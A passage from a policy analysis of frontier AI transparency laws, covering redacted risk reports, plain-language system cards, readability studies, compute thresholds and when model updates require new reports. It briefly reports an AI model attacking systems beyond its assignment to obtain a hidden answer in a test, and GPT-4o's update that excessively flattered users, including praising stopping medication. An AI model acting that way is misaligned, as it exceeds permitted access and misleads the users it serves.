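The public version of a report can also give a more confident impression than the private one, as with Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

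The difference affected how readers would judge the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Disclosing that the speedup figure might exceed two would have helped competitors little, since it doesn't explain how to achieve that speedup. Anthropic later let METR publish its own estimate of about two.

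**Does a regulator or auditor see the evidence anyway?** In this case METR saw the withheld evidence, and readers benefited. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. State law would have required less disclosure from Anthropic if the company had redacted a document of its own.

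But METR is not a regulator and cannot order the company to change anything. State officials have no routine way to see the evidence and check whether the redactions were necessary. Until audits begin in Illinois, this part of the argument depends on the goodwill of the company whose risks are being assessed.

METR's other work suggests that Anthropic does not redact everything it can. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave Anthropic the right to redact or veto their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic did neither. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

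The subject probably explains part of the difference, since evidence about the speed of research is more valuable to rivals than evidence about misalignment. The amount of access may also matter, since Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, whereas the November team saw extensive private data. If it does, evaluators with deeper access will reach better-informed conclusions but be able to show readers a smaller share of the evidence.

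Publishing the evidence later would reduce this problem. AI research moves so fast that details from October 2026 may be of little use to a competitor by the end of 2027, but scientists could still use them to check METR's reasoning. State law does not encourage delayed publication, even for the documents it covers. A developer does not have to restore redacted text after the reason for secrecy has passed, and it may delete the original after five years.

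## Writing for readers without technical training

California's SB 53 does not say how understandable a safety framework or transparency report must be. A developer can therefore publish everything the law requires, in a place that is easy to find, and still leave most readers unable to tell whether its model is dangerous. Yet in its findings for the bill, the California Legislature called for reporting that gives "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had also argued that transparency could help consumers and the public make better-informed decisions.

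### What plain language is

In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization published a plain-language standard, ISO 24495-1. Under its definition, writing is plain if its intended readers can easily find what they need, understand what they find and use it. Whether a text is plain depends on its intended readers. A paragraph on "reverse genetics" may be plain to a virologist but useless to a county health official deciding whether to buy more protective equipment.

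Plain text can be longer than the technical wording it replaces. A general reader can't tell from "Residual risk is acceptable" what risk is left or who decided to accept it, and a plain version would need more words to explain both. Simplifying a text means leaving things out, and a careless writer may leave out a fact the reader needs. Making text conspicuous doesn't help much if a large link on the homepage leads to 200 pages of jargon.

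The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 defines plain writing as clear, concise, well organized and suited to its audience. It requires federal agencies to write this way when they explain benefits, services and taxes to the public. The act doesn't apply to companies, and nobody can sue an agency for ignoring it.

Article 12 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to use "clear and plain language" when they tell people how they use personal data. In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined TikTok €750,000 because it had given Dutch users, many of them young children, a privacy statement only in English. An AI company with customers in Europe must also explain plainly what it does with their conversations, but the regulation doesn't cover what the company publishes about its models' risks, such as whether they could help someone make a nerve agent.

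### What the frontier AI laws require

The California, New York and Illinois laws don't require plain language in the documents that developers publish. They require a "short and plain statement" only in reports of critical safety incidents, which are confidential. Even in those reports, the phrase may not require much, because American lawyers know it from the federal rules for starting a lawsuit, where it means that a complaint doesn't have to set out all the evidence.

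SB 53's requirement to publish documents "clearly and conspicuously" probably doesn't oblige developers to use plain language. A prosecutor might argue that it does, since the Federal Trade Commission considers whether ordinary consumers can understand a disclosure. But in SB 53 the word "clearly" describes how a developer must publish its framework, not how it must write it. California's consumer privacy regulations explicitly require businesses to use "plain, straightforward language" and avoid technical or legal jargon, so a court would probably conclude that legislators could have added similar words to SB 53 and didn't. The ban on misleading statements doesn't require plain language either, because a statement can be true even if most people can't understand it.

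New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" could make frameworks harder to read, unless companies begin with a summary. The state's new AI office could propose a plain-language rule as part of its work on publication requirements. Illinois requires risk summaries to be in a format that computers can process, but doesn't require them to be easy for people to read. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to come with instructions that the organizations using them can understand. The EU's Code of Practice sets no such standard for the summaries that developers of general-purpose models publish.

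### Readability formulas

The cheapest way to check a text is with a formula. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed for the US Navy in 1975. It estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

For example, Anthropic describes its voluntary safety policy this way on its Transparency Hub: "The policy is centered around implementing safeguards which are proportional to the identified risks." The sentence has 14 words and 28 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59, or about 13.5, the level of a first-year college student. A simpler version, "Anthropic uses stronger safeguards when the risks are greater," has 9 words and 15 syllables, and its grade is about 7.6.

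In this case the formula gives sensible advice, because the second sentence means nearly the same thing and is easier to read. But the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. Here are two invented accounts of the same test result:

| Text | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran the probe on the base model. The score fell in the noise band, so we did not rule out the first level." | 24 | 26 | 1.9 |
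| "A version of the model without safeguards took a test of whether it could help beginners make poison. Its score was too close to the danger line for us to tell which side it belongs on." | 36 | 46 | 6.5 |

According to the formula, a seven-year-old could read the first text, but most adults could read every word of it aloud without realizing that the company might have built something dangerous. The second text scores more than four grades worse, yet it is the only one a general reader could use. The formula also ignores word order, so shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the grades.

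### Tests with real readers

A comprehension test measures whether a document meets the ISO definition by asking people to find something in it, explain it in their own words and use it to make a decision. A tester might ask readers of a system card whether the company checked if the model could help with biological weapons, what the company found, and whether a school should restrict the new model more tightly than the old one.

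Comprehension tests and readability formulas can give quite different results. In 2008, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested 749 internet users for *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*. Each person saw one version of a real company's privacy policy, with the company renamed "Acme", and answered multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the policy had a link for leaving the company's email marketing list.

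Disney's policy and that of Nextag, a shopping site, both had such a link. On the Flesch reading-ease scale, which runs up to 100 for the easiest texts, Disney's scored 32 and Nextag's 36. Yet 80% of Nextag's readers answered correctly, compared with 33% of Disney's, which is what people would get by guessing among the three possible answers. The problem with Disney's policy, which no formula based on syllables would detect, was that its only link was in the middle of a paragraph, halfway through 13 pages, with no heading nearby.

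Across the whole study, policies with better readability scores didn't produce better understanding. But even the easiest of the six policies scored 46, well below the 60 to 70 that experts recommend for a general audience, so the study doesn't rule out that a much larger improvement in readability would help.

Readability formulas are useful for finding sentences that are too long, provided nobody treats the score as proof that people understand the text. A legal requirement to reach a certain grade level would probably do some harm, because a company could meet it by cutting explanations and breaking up sentences.

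### A safety finding for a general reader

The hidden-answer test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, is a good exercise for a writer, because its result is alarming, encouraging and uncertain all at once. A plain version could be:

> OpenAI gave its AI models very hard hacking problems. It also hid a second answer that a model could get only by attacking something outside its assignment. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a serious attack in 55% of its attempts, while the newer GPT-6 Astra made none. But OpenAI planted only two targets of this kind, so the test is weak evidence of what Astra would do elsewhere.

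This version rounds 55.4% to 55% and leaves out how OpenAI built the test, but it keeps the comparison with the older model and the reason for doubt. The shorter versions below are each partly true but would mislead a reader.

| Careless version | What it loses |
|---|---|
| "GPT-6 Astra does not attack systems it shouldn't." | The doubt. A result from two targets turns into a promise about every system. |
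| "GPT-6 Astra is much safer than the last model." | The number and the kind of danger. Astra could still be worse at something else. |
| "OpenAI's AI attacks other systems more than half the time." | The comparison. The figure is for the older model, in a test that OpenAI designed to tempt it. |
| "OpenAI has cut attacks by 100%." | The starting point. Attacks could have fallen from 55% to zero or from 1% to zero. |

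The last mistake is common in advertising. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) discusses an advertisement claiming that the drug Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The risk over four years was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. (The article reverses these two figures, which contradicts the advertisement's claim that the drug reduces risk.) Patients and doctors tend to overestimate a drug's benefit when they see only the relative reduction. Readers of a system card could likewise overestimate a safeguard that "halves" the success rate of jailbreaks.

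A good summary of a zero result should include the number of attempts. If a model makes 100 independent attempts without an attack, its true rate of attack could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. With 1,000 attempts, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

### Experiments with boxes, labels and cards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its reviews of new drugs, which are a close parallel to system cards. The reviews contain the evidence on benefits and harms, but according to Schwartz and Woloshin, they typically run to hundreds of pages and are badly organized. The two doctors designed a one-page "drug facts box" with a table comparing what happened to patients who took the drug and patients who didn't.

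They and their colleague H. Gilbert Welch tested the box in two randomized trials, published in 2009. The trials had 231 and 219 participants, all aged 35 to 70, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. In the first trial, 109 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with a box for each, while 122 saw the same advertisements with the usual small print. One drug was clearly better, and 68% of the people who saw the boxes chose it, compared with 31% of the others.

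The differences in understanding were even larger. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the group with boxes recognized that the better heartburn drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the control group. In the second trial, which included a drug for preventing heart attacks, 72% of people with a box correctly identified how much the drug reduced that risk, compared with 9% of those without. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

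These results are impressive, but they don't show that layout alone made the difference. Drug advertisements usually contain no figures on how well the drug works, so the boxes gave people information that the control group mostly lacked. Layout can't make up for a missing test result in AI reports either. Schwartz and Woloshin may also have had an interest in the outcome, because they owned shares in Informulary, a company they had founded.

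They later ran two national trials with 2,944 people each. In one, percentages alone worked as well as, and sometimes better than, percentages combined with frequencies such as "3 in 100". The other tested short explanations of indirect evidence. Participants chose between a drug that reduced heart attacks and one that only lowered cholesterol. Of those given an explanation of why the difference matters, 71% chose the first drug, compared with 59% of those given none.

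System cards contain a lot of this kind of indirect evidence. A model's score on virology questions, like a cholesterol level, may predict the harm people care about but doesn't measure it. A sentence explaining this next to the score might prevent much misunderstanding.

A standard box also has limits. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, reviewed research on the fixed label that over-the-counter drugs must carry. Consumers had difficulty combining several pieces of information from the label, and the format didn't adapt well to older people or people who read poorly. Judging an AI model often requires combining information in this way, because how much a dangerous ability matters may depend on whether the safeguards work.

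In 2009, Kelley and colleagues designed a standardized label for privacy policies, based on the nutrition label. In a laboratory test with 24 people, participants found information faster and more accurately with the label than in ordinary policies, and enjoyed the task more. The team later tested standardized formats online with 789 people and again found gains in accuracy and speed.

There is less research on AI documents themselves. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed ten experts and then tested two kinds of model card on 20 analysts who used AI models at work but had no formal training in the field. The cards described a language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. After reading the standard card, almost half of the analysts couldn't correctly explain what the model did.

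Crisan and colleagues then showed the analysts a card with plainer wording, warnings and a place to try their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. But every analyst had seen the standard card first and then watched a demonstration of the new one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Neither card helped much with safety. One analyst asked how anyone would know what counts as an "unintended" use, and another took "bias" in its technical sense and didn't connect it with discrimination.

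*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each person read a one-page card about one supermarket AI system and a full report about another. To avoid the problem of order, the researchers varied which document people read first. After each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

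| Group | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public who used the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who used the report, although the instructions for the two groups differed slightly. The public also rated the card's usability at 63 out of 100 and the report's at 49. People did well with the card even though its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 11, which is high for a text aimed at everyone.

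The experiment has weaknesses. The team tested its own design, and an email could score highly by using many facts from the card even if the writer had misjudged their importance. Some participants found the card too simple for a difficult decision, and 2.92 out of 5 is a modest result for a page the team had spent months refining.

None of these experiments used a frontier developer's system card, which is much harder to understand. The assessment in Anthropic's 2024 card for Claude 3.5 took up 6 pages, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), while the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200. If analysts with relevant experience read a short card and still struggle to say what a simple model does, most people will probably learn very little from one that long.

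### Who reads these documents

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect even a well-written summary to fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandatory disclosure rarely helps the people it is meant to help. Most people don't want to study a subject before every decision, and many lack the reading or math skills to do it. Every disclosure also competes with all the others for readers' time. In 2008 two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that reading privacy policies word for word would take an American internet user about 201 hours a year. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording can solve this, because the decisions are complicated and a form that makes them look simple probably leaves something out.

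There is good evidence that people ignore such documents. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software stores and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement. The share of ordinary users who read system cards is probably not much larger.

Defenders of disclosure reply that most people don't need to read a document to benefit from it, because journalists, researchers and large buyers read it for them. This already happens with frontier AI. SaferAI read twelve companies' safety frameworks and published scores that anyone can compare quickly. Commentators point out missing results within days of a release. A hospital group choosing an AI model can ask its supplier about a weakness described on page 140 of a report, and every hospital in the group benefits from the answer.

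This reply is stronger for catastrophic risks than for drugs or privacy. A patient who learns that a drug is dangerous can take a different one, but someone who switches chatbots is no safer from an engineered virus. People can act on information about such a risk mainly as voters, employees or members of organizations, and for that it is often enough that someone they trust has read the card. Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism concerns disclosure meant to improve individual choices, so it has less force here.

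Even expert readers have limited time. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, a 200-page card takes about five and a half hours to read. A reporter who has to publish the same afternoon will rely on the company's announcement, which the company wrote to sell the model. A small newspaper or school district may have nobody who can interpret the card. And if a widely read journalist drops a caveat, thousands of people read the claim without it.

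Plain language would help professional readers as well. In the experiment by Bogucka and colleagues, the one-page card raised developers' scores by about 1.4 points and compliance experts' by 1.3, compared with 1.0 for the public. The professionals gained more even though they could presumably cope better with the long report. So even if Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right that ordinary people will never read these documents, companies have a good reason to write them clearly.

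People can now also ask an AI model to explain a system card. This is quick and often works well, particularly for definitions. But readers have to know what to ask, the model may be made by the company whose safety is in question, and it can't supply test results that the company left out of the card.

### What a layered document should contain

A company can serve several kinds of reader by publishing a short summary of its findings, followed by a fuller account and then the technical evidence. Schwartz and Woloshin planned something similar for drugs. Consumers would get a simple box based on the best trial, while doctors would get a version that also named the rating scales and cutoffs and included data from all the main trials.

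Layers can hide information too. McDonald and colleagues tested privacy policies that had a one-screen summary linked to the full text. People answered questions faster with these than with ordinary policies, but often wrongly. Of those with the ordinary policy, 86% correctly answered whether IBM's website used cookies, compared with 69% of those with the layered one, which mentioned only in passing that people could turn cookies off. People with layered policies answered less accurately on subjects that the summary left out, and few seemed to read past the first page. In 2019 the French data protection regulator fined Google €50 million, partly because users sometimes needed five or six steps to find out how the company used their data.

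Most readers will read only the first page. It has to include the most worrying result, even if the company thinks its safeguards are adequate, and list the serious risks that the company didn't test for. The company shouldn't choose the topics, since it could then leave out whichever risk looked worst that year. A regulator or an industry body could set a fixed list of topics, so that readers could compare companies' pages.

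| Layer | Main readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| One page | General public, local officials | What the model does and who can use it; for each main risk, the result, a comparison with the previous model and how sure the company is; the main safeguards; risks not tested; a contact for questions |
| About ten pages | Journalists, buyers, legislators | For each important test, the task, the score, the danger threshold, the number of attempts and who ran it; known weaknesses in the safeguards; disagreements with outside evaluators |
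| Full system card | Researchers, auditors, regulators | Methods and settings, complete results, data files, and the reasons for any redactions |

The one-page layer should put each risk next to the safeguard meant to reduce it. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a later review that Woloshin co-wrote, similarly argues for showing a drug's benefits beside its harms, because patients have to weigh one against the other. If a company reports on page 1 that its model can help people make a known poison, and explains on page 90 that it blocks nearly all such requests, most readers will see the risk and miss the safeguard. Putting the safeguard on page 1 and the risk on page 90 would reassure readers more but mislead them just as much.

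The layers must also agree with one another. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates a research view and a policy view from the same record. Readers can trace each score through five levels, from a family of tests down to the exact scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced problems in one version of that test. A company that linked every number on its first page to the evidence in this way would find it harder to publish a cheerful summary of a worrying result.

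Such links work only if the evidence has been published. Reuel and colleagues applied their system to public reports on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organization had reported a score. A plain summary of an incomplete report might make weak evidence look conclusive, so developers should also state on the first page when nobody outside the company has checked a result.

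A developer could test the first page at little cost by showing it to 50 people without technical training and asking them whether the new model is more dangerous than the last one, in what way, and how confident the company is. If 20 of them get an answer wrong, the page needs rewriting, whatever its Flesch-Kincaid grade. Most of the layout and standard explanations could stay the same from one model to the next, so later releases would need only a smaller test of the new findings.

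## Which model changes require a new or revised report

AI companies often change a model without changing its name. In California, a changed model requires a new transparency report only if it is a frontier model and is either new or "substantially modified". New York and Illinois use the same wording. Anyone with the right figures can calculate whether a model is a frontier model, but outsiders rarely have them. Whether the model has changed enough to require a new report depends heavily on the developer's own judgment.

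### Adding up the computation

Under the California Legislature's rule, later training counts toward the threshold, so a model's total can keep growing after release. The table below adds dates to the earlier example of a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and another 3 × 10^25 in later training.

| Month | Event | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
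| January | Original training run | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| February | Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| March | First release | None | 9 × 10^25 |
| June | More reinforcement learning, then an update | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The developer can release the model in March without a transparency report, because the total is still below 10^26. The June update takes the total over the threshold, so the developer must publish a report with it. Arguing that the June training changed little would be a weak defense, because the model was not a frontier model before June and therefore counts as a new one. Whether an update is a substantial modification matters only for later updates.

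Computing used to answer customers' questions doesn't count toward the total, because it isn't training. If a developer builds two products from one base model, it counts the base model's training in full toward each product's total, so one product can be a frontier model while the other is not.

SB 53 is less clear about distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's output. The small model is not a modified version of the large one, so the computing used to train the large one probably doesn't count toward the small one's total. SB 53 also doesn't mention the computing used to produce the output. The EU's AI Act is clearer, because one of its recitals lists generating synthetic data among the activities whose computing a developer must count.

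### Most Claude models of 2026 were below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These figures greatly affect how much SB 53 covers. The forum user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) quotes the company as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes that the figures include reinforcement learning.

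SB 53 therefore did not require transparency reports for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic publishes detailed system cards at launch, but it could legally have published nothing for those models. The duty to report critical safety incidents also covers only frontier models.

Outsiders can only guess which models are above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks several of the Opus models were below it, while the Mythos and Fable models may be above. Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, so even close observers can be far off. Readers of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 therefore can't be sure that California required it. Brookings was probably wrong to put the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs, since "most" implies that some Claude models reach it.

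The threshold will miss more models as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that the methods new in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling the computation would. If so, a developer could use them to match a model that took 2.7 × 10^26 operations with one that takes 9 × 10^25. The new model would be just as capable and dangerous, but it would not need a report.

Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. McCandlish also says the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the rules because of the current threshold. That would be another obstacle besides SB 53's narrow definition of an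 incident, but outsiders can't check his claim because AI companies usually keep their computing figures secret.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, objects that a bill Anthropic drafted with the 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue test like California's would exempt most startups for now. But Sacks has a point about the longer term, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed compute threshold therefore covers more ordinary companies each year. It also misses some of the most efficient developers.

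California can't adjust the computing threshold quickly because only legislators can change SB 53's definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, along with the bill's coverage of models below the threshold, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

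### What "substantially modified" could mean

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" and leaves each large developer to explain its own test in its safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so nobody has to explain what the phrase means for them.

A large developer can't avoid the duty by defining it narrowly. If its framework counted only models with new names, the attorney general could still argue that a heavily retrained model under the old name was "substantially modified" in the ordinary sense. But a court would probably give a reasonable test some weight, because the Legislature asked developers to write one.

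California's training-data law, AB 2013, defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The official summary of SB 53 begins by describing that law, so a prosecutor could argue that legislators had its definition in mind. A developer could reply that legislators knew how to define the term and, in SB 53, chose to let companies define it.

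SB 53's rule on counting computation gives some support to a broad reading, because it lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications", which implies that both are material modifications. However, that rule is about adding up operations. If every round of fine-tuning required a new report, a company that adjusts its models weekly would have to publish 52 reports a year on each. JD Supra's legal guide *California SB 53* advises developers to define the term in an internal policy that addresses fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes.

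Reinforcement learning belongs on that list. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The three versions were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, before reinforcement learning, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Anthropic tested models under varying conditions, so small differences may not mean much. Names are also a poor guide to whether a model has changed, since "3.6" is a nickname for an update that Anthropic released in October 2024 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same name as the previous version.

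### The tests companies have written

OpenAI does not clearly state in its legal framework which model changes require a new or revised report under California law. It says its model reports are what California calls transparency reports, but its rule for updating them covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act. Under that rule, OpenAI will update a report if its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable have been "materially undermined". OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed, partly to decide whether a report needs updating.

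OpenAI's framework doesn't say that its European rule also covers California's reporting duty, though OpenAI could argue that it does, since it sells its main models in both places. California requires a public report when a model is substantially modified, even if the modification makes it safer, so a company could follow the European rule and still miss that duty. OpenAI therefore seems to have left out something that California law requires it to describe, and the omission will be harder to defend under New York's "in detail" wording.

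OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has a more useful test. The April 2025 version applies to new frontier models and to major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights or adding significant features, if those changes make the earlier assessment no longer applicable. It also covers small updates and distilled models that are unexpectedly capable. OpenAI could easily adapt this test into a definition for California.

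Under its framework, Google DeepMind looks for new capabilities or performance gains that could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Amazon similarly promises in its 2025 framework to run new tests before any major update that could meaningfully increase a deployed model's abilities. Both criteria would miss a change that made a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

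Anthropic has used different wording in three documents to describe when its proposed federal law would require a new or updated system card. In 2025, its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* called for a new card when a company adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing model. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, a post about the same proposal, called for an updated card if a model is "substantially revised". In December, when Anthropic announced its legal framework for California, it summarized the proposal again and used "substantially modified". A company could revise a model thoroughly without adding any new capability, so the choice of wording would affect whether it had to publish a card.

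Anthropic has used a more precise rule for its own safety tests. The 2025 versions of its voluntary policy required a full assessment once a model's effective compute was at least four times that of the last model assessed, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. This rule covered testing, not publishing, but it dealt with the accumulation of small changes, which SB 53 does not address. If each of ten updates raises a model's score on a hacking test by three points, the tenth version scores 30 points above the one in the report, even though no single update may count as substantial. Developers should therefore compare each update with the version they last reported on, rather than with the previous version.

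### Seven hard cases

The table applies four tests to the same changes. Every case except the smaller derived model begins with a frontier model that already has a report. The California column uses the ordinary meaning of the statute. "Doubtful" means that a lawyer could reasonably argue either side.

| Change | California's "substantially modified" | Google DeepMind's capability test | OpenAI's rule for EU reports | Anthropic's "substantial and new capability" |
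|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety patch:** training makes the model refuse a newly found way of asking about nerve agents | Probably not | No | Not for the patch, but perhaps for the discovery | No |
| **Changed system prompt:** new standing instructions make a chatbot more flattering | Doubtful | No | Only if a severe risk rises materially | No |
| **New tools:** the model can now run code and operate laboratory equipment | Doubtful | Probably | Probably | Probably |
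| **More computing per answer:** the model can reason for ten times as long | Doubtful | Yes, if it performs much better | Yes, if a severe risk rises materially | Only if it can do something new |
| **Loosened safeguard:** paying customers no longer face a filter on virology questions | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably | No |
| **Smaller derived model:** a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | No, because it is not a frontier model | Probably not | Needs its own report as a new model | Yes, as a new model |
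| **Unannounced update:** retraining changes behavior under the same name | Yes, if the change is large | Only if it performs much better | Only if a severe risk rises materially | Only if it adds a capability |

Four entries in California's column are doubtful because a system prompt, a tool, a longer reasoning limit and a filter all change what customers get without changing the model's weights. If "model" means only the trained weights, none of these changes modifies the model.

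SB 53 supports both a broad reading of "model" that includes system prompts and a narrow one that excludes them. It defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that turns input into output, which is broad enough to include a prompt and perhaps a filter. It also defines a model weight as a parameter "in" a frontier model, so the weights seem to be only part of the model. But it defines a frontier model as one that a developer "trained" with a certain amount of computing, and system prompts aren't trained. It also treats other software as something a customer can combine with the model, which suggests that a tool is separate from it.

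The broader reading fits the law's purpose better. A transparency report summarizes the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, which usually depends on safeguards outside the model's weights. If the company removes the virology filter, the old summary no longer describes what customers are using. A cautious developer would treat such a change as a substantial modification, but a court might not require it to.

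Extra computing per answer can make a large difference to what a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), showed that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The institute had already found in March 2026 that modest limits understate what models can do in cyberattacks. A report should therefore state the limit the developer used in its tests. If a company tests a model with one limit and later sells it with a limit ten times as high, the published result may be too low even though the model is identical.

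Tests based only on capability would miss the change to the virology filter, which lets many more people use the model's knowledge of virology without adding to that knowledge. OpenAI's European rule handles this case best, because its test is whether the company's reasons for accepting the risk still hold.

Safety patches should not normally require a full report. If a company had to prepare 200 pages before blocking a dangerous answer, it would either delay the patch or ignore the law. But the problem that prompted a patch may show that the last report was wrong, and the patch can have side effects, such as making the model refuse legitimate questions from doctors. A few lines in a public log would be enough to disclose both without delaying the patch.

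A computing threshold can exempt a widely used product, such as the derived model. At 5 × 10^25 operations, the model is outside California's law, but it is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so its developer must send a report to the AI Office. Read literally, Anthropic's proposal would require a system card for any new model from a covered company.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a developer can badly misjudge how much an update changes a model. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. Users soon posted conversations in which the model flattered them excessively and, in one case, praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

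In posts on April 29 and May 2, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had combined several changes to training, one of which rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the part of training that had kept flattery in check. The usual automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Because OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle, it did not announce the update in advance.

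SB 53 was not yet law, and GPT-4o may have been below its threshold. If a frontier model changed this much today, its developer would probably have to publish a new report in California, because the change was large enough for ordinary users to notice within days. AB 2013's definition supports this conclusion. The change would probably not meet Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's tests, because flattery is not a new capability. OpenAI's European rule would apply only if the flattery materially increased a severe risk, such as harmful manipulation.

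Even a full Californian report might not have informed users of the problem, because flattery falls outside both the basic facts and the summaries of catastrophic risk. A short public note on what OpenAI had changed and which tests it had run would have been more useful and given users a reason to look for side effects. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

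Another problem is that the developer must decide whether a change is substantial before the public has used it, because the report is due no later than the release. The law has no rule on whether the company must publish a report late if an apparently minor update turns out to be substantial. The natural reading is that the company has been in breach since the release. But a company in OpenAI's position could restore the old version within a few days and argue that a report on a withdrawn model would be pointless.

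### How the European Union keeps reports current

The EU's Code of Practice has both a deadline and a risk trigger, and OpenAI's European rule follows the same risk trigger. The Code gives examples of what can undermine a signatory's reasons for accepting a risk, including further training, new tools, more computing per answer, changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. Better testing methods can also undermine those reasons if they suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong. OpenAI's framework has a shorter list, which includes further training, riskier uses and serious incidents but not tools or computing per answer.

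If a signatory itself plans the change, it must complete the updated report before releasing the changed model. That is close to California's timing.

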